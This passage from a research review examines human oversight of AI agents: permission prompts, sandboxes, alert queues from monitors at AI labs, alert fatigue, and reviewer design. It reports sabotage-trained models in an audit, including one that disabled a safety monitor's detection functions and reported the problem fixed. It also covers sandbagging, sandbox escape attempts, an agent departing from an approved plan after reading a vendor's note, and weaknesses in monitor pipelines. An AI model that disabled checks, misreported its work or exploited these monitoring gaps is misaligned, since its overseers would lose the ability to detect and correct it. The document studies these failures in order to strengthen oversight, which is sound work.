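People with the consequence prompt were more inclined to refuse requests than people with the short description, but they also told safe and unsafe requests apart better (a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.3). Most of the improvement came from having more information. After adjustment, people with the consequence prompt did 7.9 points better than people with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better, so organising the facts may not have helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

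Real reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests, since they see so few that they have little reason to stay suspicious. The consequence statement also has to come from software that tracks each file's origin. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Reviewers might assume that the actions it missed were safe, much as readers trust unhighlighted text.

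Good prompts also take time to answer. At the median times in the table, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence prompt. A team will have time for the consequence prompt only if it asks about fewer actions.

### Asking less often

Cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people refuse more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some actions run and asked about the rest, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance ("allow",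 "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Screening removed almost half of the prompts, but people did not refuse more of the excessive actions that remained. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might decide they want travel insurance, for example. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how fewer prompts would affect someone who normally sees hundreds.

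### Approving a plan instead of each step

Plan-level approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. A person who could not tell whether a shell command is safe may well notice that the plan would replace a database that only needed a repair. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, and rejecting one early leaves no changes to undo.

However, an agent may not keep to a plan after the user approves it. In the invoice example, the user approved a good plan, "reconcile the invoices and send the totals to the auditor", but the agent then read the vendor's note and departed from the plan. Asking the user to approve each action can catch this, but people often cannot interpret the actions as they are shown. Plans are therefore useful for settling the goal and the method, but the software still has to check each action against the limits that the user approved.

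### Sandboxes and irreversible actions

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Prompts address the likelihood, and sandboxes address the damage. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent, so a bad command cannot reach files or websites outside it, even if nobody reads the prompt. Willison prefers this kind of protection. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of the developers said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment.

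*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools or connections to other services. A sandbox also can't stop a harmful action that the task requires it to permit, such as sending an email to an auditor.

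Approval prompts are best used for risky actions that are sometimes acceptable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working scientific computing system that uses such prompts. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but they must ask before writing anywhere else, partly because such a change could loosen the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off other confirmations.

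| Remedy | Main benefit | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, with a classifier screening the rest | Less fatigue | Harm that the classifier misses |
| Approval of plans | People consider the goal and method | Departures from the plan |
| Sandbox | Limits damage without relying on attention | Harm inside the boundary or through permitted channels |
| Prompts for irreversible actions only | Attention goes to the costliest mistakes | Actions that the software wrongly treats as reversible |

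The remedies have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them, although no study has tested them together. A team could run the agent in a sandbox, let it make edits that version control can reverse, and have a classifier screen everything else, with people later reviewing some of the actions it flags. The team would then ask a person to approve only actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, publishing data or changing a live system. Each prompt should state what the user originally allowed, what will happen and why it cannot be reversed. If these prompts still appear dozens of times a day, the team should restrict the agent's access before asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

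## Alerts and the queue of flagged cases

A company that runs thousands of agents can't ask a person to approve every action, so it lets most work proceed and uses a monitor to check the traces for signs of trouble. People then review some of the flagged cases. Like people who answer permission prompts all day, these reviewers are prone to alert fatigue. When harmful traces are very rare, even an accurate monitor also produces mostly false alerts, and reviewers can't fix that by paying closer attention.

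### From monitor to reviewer

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company watches the agents that its own staff use:

1. Two monitors, both running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious ones. One reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads the prompts. They cover some kinds of traffic fully and sample the rest.
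2. Filters remove common kinds of false alarm. For the monitor that also reads prompts, they discard 95% of the flags.
3. A summarising tool condenses what remains and picks out the most concerning actions.
4. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate any that need investigation.

The pipeline runs after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the first harmful action. It can still help people reverse the damage and stop the agent from repeating the action.

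### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real depends on three numbers: the share of transcripts that are harmful (p, the base rate), the monitor's catch rate (H) and its false-alarm rate (F). True alerts make up pH of all transcripts and false alerts make up (1 − p)F, so

share of alerts that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a monitor screens a million transcripts, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are real. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 1,009 alerts at random will see 0.45 true ones on average (50 × 9/1,009) and has a 63% chance of seeing none.

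When people can read only a small part of the queue, reducing false alarms helps far more than slightly raising the catch rate. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful transcripts would raise the number this reviewer could expect to see to only 0.50. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 109 alerts, 9 of them true, and the reviewer could expect to see 4.1 of the true ones.

### Ranking and filtering the flags

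Reviewers can prioritize alerts instead of picking them at random. In the invented figures below, the monitor also sorts its alerts into three severity levels, which are informative but imperfect.

| Severity | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Medium | 3 | 265 | 1.1% |
| Low | 1 | 700 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who starts at the top reads all 40 high alerts and 10 of the medium ones, and can expect to see 5.1 true alerts, compared with 0.45 under random selection. But the true alert at the bottom, which had a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer under random selection, now has none. If the monitor underrates a whole category of harm, such as sabotage that resembles an ordinary bug, nobody will read those cases.

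The reviewer could guard against this by reading the 40 high alerts and choosing the other 10 at random from everything else. This would barely change the expected number of true alerts (5.0), but it would be slow, because the reviewer would find a true alert among the random picks only about once every 24 weeks.

A second-stage filter shrinks the queue instead of reordering it. Suppose it removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 80% of the true ones, leaving 57 alerts. The reviewer reads 50 of them and recognises 80% of the harmful ones.

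| Stage | Harmful transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | 1,000 |
| Kept by the filter | 7.2 | 50 |
| Read by the reviewer | 6.3 | 43.7 |
| Recognised as harmful | 5.0 | – |

Each step keeps at least 80% of the harmful transcripts that reach it, but together the steps lose half of all harmful transcripts. A company that publishes only its monitor's catch rate, here 90%, therefore misleads readers about how many its staff will find.

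### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how many cases their monitors flag inside each company. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' trajectories (traces) over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

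*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), makes the two companies' figures comparable. The OpenAI figures imply that people received between 0.001% and 0.01% of the trajectories (1,000 out of 100 million and 1,000 out of 10 million, respectively). For Anthropic, the report combines several company statements. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so they must process between 50 and 100 million, of which people read about 50 transcripts.

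| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months | 50–100 million transcripts a week (estimate) |
| Flagged | About 1,000 at moderate severity; no count of milder flags | About 100,000 a week |
| Sent to people | About 1,000, or 46 a week | About 50 a week |
| Share of monitored activity | 0.001–0.01% | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The two companies' figures in the bottom row measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is more thorough. OpenAI counts only alerts above a certain severity, while Anthropic counts every flag. The companies may also divide their agents' work into units of different length, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

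Review could still be working when people read only a tiny share of flags, since 50 well-chosen transcripts could include the worst ones. That depends on how well the software chooses. At Anthropic, people read one flag in 2,000. If the filters still discard 95% of flags, about 5,000 remain each week, and the summariser has to pick one in a hundred of those for people to read.

There is little evidence on how well it does so. Anthropic added five transcripts to a day of ordinary traffic, all from an internal exercise in which staff had imitated a misbehaving agent. The second stage surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also said it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many harmful cases the new version drops. In its August 2026 risk report, as Pistillo and colleagues quote it, Anthropic "did not run extensive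 evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

OpenAI's main evidence is that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others they had not. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but employees can only report what they notice, so the comparison is little evidence that the monitor catches harm that is hard to notice.

The queue can also be too slow. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation. Reviewers could not keep up either pace during a surge of flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to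 read them all, although a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency.

### False alarms and workload in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals have dealt with crowded alert queues for decades. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts in prescribing software. Doctors often have good reason to override a warning, so these figures are not miss rates. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, an override rate does not show whether someone considered each case carefully.

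Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts: they may be overloaded, or they may become desensitised. Overloaded clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more work or more irrelevant information to sort through. Desensitisation would show up as a good response to a new alert that gradually declined. The researchers analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and the typical clinician accepted 19% of these reminders.

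| Difference between clinicians, or over time | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up 5 points more of all reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | No significant difference |
| Time since a new reminder appeared | No pattern of decline |

The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians with more repeats accepted fewer reminders, even after the researchers adjusted for how many reminders each clinician received.

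Clutter therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of work. The number of interruptions doesn't fully explain the results, because clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders after the same adjustments. But the study measured total work by visits per year, which doesn't capture how rushed a clinician is when an alert appears. The study was also observational, and patients who set off many reminders tend to have complicated problems that compete for a doctor's attention.

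Evidence on whether repeated alerts desensitise clinicians is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts about clinical trials in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. They also cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own study of drug warnings could not settle the question because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings.

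Hospital bedside monitors can produce an extreme number of alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive care patients in 31 days. Staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day. Of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that experts checked, 88.8% were false. At a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses responded more slowly when they had faced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This suggests that false alarms slow responses, although the delay may also arise because patients whose monitors sound constantly keep nurses busier.

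In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed practitioners in security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network for attacks. The practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects unusual behaviour that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. The study collected opinions and did not measure rates. Still, the same thing will happen with AI agents, which often do odd things because a user asked them to. A more sensitive detector cannot solve this, because the monitor or the reviewer needs information about what the user wanted.

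### When real cases are rare

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without interruptions. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity made people more willing to say that nothing was there (a shift in criterion) but no less able to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity).

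Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect mostly vanished when people could take back their last answer, because they often noticed a target just after responding. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people who could correct their answers still missed many rare targets in harder, more realistic images. An undo button on a review screen is therefore worth having, but it probably won't be enough.

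Nobody has established how large the effect is for people reading transcripts, which takes minutes instead of seconds and involves more reasoning. If the effect is similar, filtering would make reviewers better at recognising real alerts, as well as leaving them fewer alerts to read. In the worked example, 0.9% of the monitor's alerts are real before filtering, close to the condition in which volunteers missed 30%. After filtering, about 13% are real, close to the condition in which they missed 16%.

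### What a person found in flagged transcripts

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review flags at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), who describe an audit at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. Two other models were not trained to sabotage. An AI agent acting as auditor then tested all five in about 2,100 conversations, scored each conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a report on each model.

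One researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

The automated auditor's scores and summaries for individual conversations were almost always right, but combining thousands of them hid the evidence. For example, if a model scores 9 for sabotage in 10 conversations and an average of 2 in the other 1,990, its overall average is 2.035. A harmless but erratic model could easily score higher. The researcher instead read the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

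The audit therefore supports having software rank individual cases and a person read the top ones. It is weaker evidence that people are good at judging flags in general, because it involved one expert and three of the five models were saboteurs, so the targets were not rare. All three saboteurs sometimes acted so blatantly that a reader could hardly mistake it for an accident. The harmless models were also unusually badly behaved. Compared with an ordinary production model, the saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone, and the automated auditor could have identified them without help.

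Reviewers did much worse in the sandbagging audit described earlier, where the guilty models were trying to fool them. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove sabotage. An auditor would have to compare success rates over many tasks, which a queue of individual alerts does not support.

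Monitoring can also catch models that an audit misses. In a later exercise that Anthropic describes, its audit did not detect a model trained to add flaws to code only under certain conditions, but its monitors flagged the harmful behaviour when it occurred. This is a reason to keep reading flags from real work after a model passes its audit.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a flag makes a monitor catch more problems, but it can lead people to find fewer of them. The next table extends the worked example to a reviewer who reads 50 alerts at random.

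| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | True alerts the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 9 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| High | 6 | 60 | 4.5 |

The high threshold misses four harmful transcripts, but the reviewer sees ten times as many true alerts as with the medium threshold. A team that cannot rank its alerts should therefore set the threshold high enough that reviewers can read nearly every alert. With a good ranking, the threshold matters less because reviewers don't reach the bottom of the list. The software can still store weaker flags, which investigators may want to search once they know what to look for.

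A high threshold also requires checking some of the cases that fall below it. When Anthropic reviewed its training monitors and automated evaluation scores, it chose a substantial minority of transcripts by methods that did not depend on the model's scores, such as random sampling and keyword searches. It did not find many important misses. Reading random transcripts can reveal common kinds of misses but not rare ones. If someone reads 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

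### Grouping related flags

The evidence on repeated alerts suggests that displays should group them. An agent that tries the same blocked command 40 times should produce one alert with a count. Grouping would also make a surge easier to handle, since 5,000 flags from one incident may have only a few causes.

Grouping related requests can reveal harm as well as reduce clutter. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the company has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time, because each request seemed harmless by itself.

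But grouping events can hide the most important one, as the averages did in the saboteur audit. If 39 attempts failed and the fortieth succeeded, an alert titled "40 blocked commands" is worse than no grouping. The heading should describe the most serious event in the group, and a new kind of behaviour should start a new alert, even from the same agent.

### Severity levels and what each one triggers

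A severity level is useful if it determines what happens next. For the most severe alerts, waiting for a person may take too long. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. Ending the task matters because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, an agent that has only one action blocked can keep looking for workarounds at machine speed. But a false alarm destroys someone's work, so automatic stops suit only events that are serious and easy to recognise.

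Teams also need to decide what "severe" means, because a scale based only on sinister intent will rank careless destruction too low. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs at Anthropic, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasised the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, and said it would like the pipeline to surface such cases.

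On a single scale, a certain but trivial breach of the rules and a doubtful sign of sabotage could both score 5, though the first might need a note in a weekly report and the second might need a careful reading the same day. One way to distinguish them is to score the actual or possible damage separately from the likelihood that the agent did something wrong.

### The evidence an alert carries

Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict first may simply agree with it, as DeepMind's fact-checkers did, so an alert should lead with evidence. It also needs the context that lets a reviewer recognise a benign trigger. An alert for a case like the deleted jobs might look like this, with invented details:

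| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Agent deleted 212 jobs on a shared cluster; 9 belonged to its user |
| Request | "Clear out my failed runs" |
| Evidence | The command and the cluster's own log, both linked |
| Current state | Agent still running and still able to delete jobs |
| Related flags | Two similar deletions by other agents this month |
| Monitor's assessment | Opens after the reviewer records a judgement |

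The second and third rows let the reviewer compare what the user asked for with what happened, without relying on the agent's account or the monitor's summary. The fourth shows whether the decision is urgent. No study has tested this layout. The last row is the most doubtful, because hiding the monitor's reasoning will slow reviewers down, and they may miss a subtle problem that the reasoning could have revealed. A team could instead show, from the start, the passages the monitor flagged and hide only its conclusion.

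### An empty queue

A lack of flagged cases can mean that agents are behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons risks did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and reviewers received no flags from some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic later scanned the transcripts it had kept, the scan flagged 62 that were not from deliberate testing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, none of them showed concerning misuse.

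The same summary describes agents that worked on a sensitive cluster outside the monitoring system. Staff learned of them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

The screen should therefore show other information beside the queue of alerts, such as how many transcripts the monitor read that day, which groups of agents it did not cover, and when a test alert last passed through the whole pipeline. An analyst has some reason to relax after reading "No alerts from 2.1 million transcripts; last test alert arrived at 09:40", but not after reading only "No alerts".

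## Organising reviewers' work so that they keep checking

A good display can still fail if reviewers see the AI's verdict before they have thought about the case, or if they have too many cases to read that day. Their employer controls both conditions. Experiments support showing the verdict only after reviewers have thought about the case, but the usual advice on breaks, rotation and independence rests mostly on reasoning.

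### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is any step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think the case through, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out in a hospital. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms on 199 online workers. The workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate a quarter of the time.

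In the first form, workers decided before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately, and some of these groups also saw a confidence score.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
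|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did far worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67%, against 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately). A team should use forcing only if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a good answer.

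The three forms did not differ significantly, so the choice between them can be based on the time they take. A 30-second wait per case adds 50 minutes over 100 cases. Having reviewers decide first takes as long as a proper judgement, but it leaves a record of what they thought.

Users found the forcing designs significantly more complex. On average, they also trusted and preferred them less, though not significantly. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs. The benefit of forcing varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

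### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some work has found forcing can worsen automation bias.

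Forcing people to check advice can also lead them to refuse good advice. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people made a complex decision in several steps, with AI advice at each step. They became more critical and relied less on wrong advice, but they also relied less on the AI's final advice overall and felt less confident. The problem was smaller when people handled the intermediate advice well.

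The risk of deciding first is that people defend the answer they have given, which makes a confident reviewer who is wrong hard to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 decisions in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after adjustment for whether each answer was right. Someone who switched half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5.

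A team should delay showing the AI's conclusion but keep the evidence visible, because withholding information is not useful in itself. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, one with 264 people finding shortest paths and one with 210 people correcting short texts. Showing part of an explanation reduced overreliance compared with showing none, but showing all of it worked better. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a complete explanation of a route is easy to check.

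### Blind first review

In blind first review, the first reviewer never sees the AI's verdict, because even experienced reviewers may find it hard to set aside once they have seen it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

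*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta uses blind review to judge conversations between customers and its business agents. An AI judge and a person label each conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands; otherwise the case goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the AI's reasoning. The most skilled annotators then audit a sample of those decisions.

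The next table shows catch rates and false-alarm rates calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Luo and Gao report. An uncompleted task counts as the error to be caught.

| | AI judge alone | Person alone | Combined process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: catch rate | 87% | 65% | 85% |
| Agent A: false-alarm rate | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| Agent B: catch rate | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Agent B: false-alarm rate | 31% | 49% | 29% |

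For agent A, the combined process caught about as many failures as the AI judge and raised half as many false alarms. Meta did not compare the process with one in which the first reviewer saw the verdict, so the improvement over one person may have come from the second reviewer rather than the blinding. Luo and Gao also give no confidence intervals.

The process requires a person to read every case in full, and a second reading whenever the person and the AI disagree. It also closes a case when both make the same mistake, so someone should reread a sample of the cases on which they agree. If a queue contains only flagged cases, its reviewers already know the monitor's verdict. Mixing in unflagged cases makes that verdict harder to infer.

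### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was artificial. Screeners therefore see weapons more often than passengers carry them, and they find out immediately when they miss one.

The laboratory searches described earlier offer some support for the principle. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a good threshold for reporting targets when targets then became rare and the feedback stopped. This result comes from bursts of practice and may not apply to a single planted weapon in a long shift. For language model answers, Shimabukuro (2026) reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which payment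 and feedback on each item together raised the share of faulty answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%.

Meta puts unannounced test cases in its reviewers' normal queue and also tests them every two weeks. It has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result. When quality fell below a set level, Meta investigated the cause. After such investigations, reviewers on one product identified 80% of failed conversations, up from 58%, and reviewers on another identified 81% of gaps in business information, up from 24%. Luo and Gao present these gains as recoveries from incidents. There was no control group, and guidelines and training changed over the same period. Later, the reviewers' labels agreed completely with the audit. Luo and Gao treated this as a loss of measurement, because perfect agreement can mean that the audit no longer checks anything.

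*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that reviewers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to evaluate performance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores rather than to catch errors. They may, for instance, learn to recognise the planted cases. Telling reviewers in advance that planted cases exist, and keeping individual results out of pay decisions, should reduce both problems.

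### The exam proctors

In Duolingo's online English test, a model analyses the rhythm of a test taker's typing and flags people who may be copying text from another source. A human proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert. In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee added fake alerts to 170 sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found any misconduct. The proctors did not know that fake alerts had been added, and the test takers already had their certified scores.

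ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a Duolingo talk, reports that proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts they reviewed, although they consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks.

The guidelines may have contributed. They listed "irregular typing patterns" as a suspicious behaviour, which the model had already flagged, so proctors could count the alert itself as evidence that it was correct. In March 2025 Duolingo removed that item from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. It repeated the test that July with another 170 sessions.

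| Alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Fake, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

If every genuine alert was correct, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7, so proctors became more discerning as well as more willing to reject. But nobody knows how many were correct. Other things may also have changed in the months between the two tests, and each national group had only 15 to 30 test takers. The gap for Indian test takers did not narrow. Even so, the gap between Western and Chinese test takers is a reason to break down reviewers' decisions by the group of people they affect.

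Duolingo also split one of its questions for proctors in two. Proctors used to be asked whether the model had detected headphones, and they would answer no for a hearing aid so that the test taker wouldn't be penalised. This gave the model incorrect feedback that its detection was wrong. Proctors now answer separately whether the detection was right and whether the person broke a rule.

### What the tutors needed

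Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, as well as teaching and marking, each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The load was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

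In week nine, the researchers added features to the interface and revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive conversations | Filter for choosing what to review | Seven tutors valued the control; the work still felt repetitive |
| Isolation from other tutors | Page for sharing conversations | Gave tutors a sense of community |
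| No comments on their reviews | Feedback inbox | Helped, but tutors wanted it more often |
| No contact with students | One-way messages to students | Allowed direct corrections but little connection |
| No visible effect | One revision of the assistant | Made the purpose clearer; doubts about impact remained |
| No agreed standard | No direct remedy | Tutors still gave contradictory feedback |

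One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. An interface also cannot make feedback matter if nobody uses that feedback to change the system.

The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the study did not measure how many faults they caught. The filter could even lower the catch rate, because tutors who pick the interesting conversations leave the dull ones unread. An employer could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

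### A laboratory with a standard

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory whose scientists tested AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's agreed rule was to average each fly's speed first and then average across flies, but an agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

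They also used quick checks of their own. When an agent classified leg movements, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate in a walking fly. If the positions didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. The plot could still look normal when every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one.

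These cases come from one laboratory and cannot establish how often reviewers miss such faults, but they show that a reviewer needs to know the method and have time to inspect it. Passi and Singh therefore ask organisations to specify who can stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to count this oversight as part of those people's work instead of adding it to a full workload.

### Caseloads, breaks and rotation

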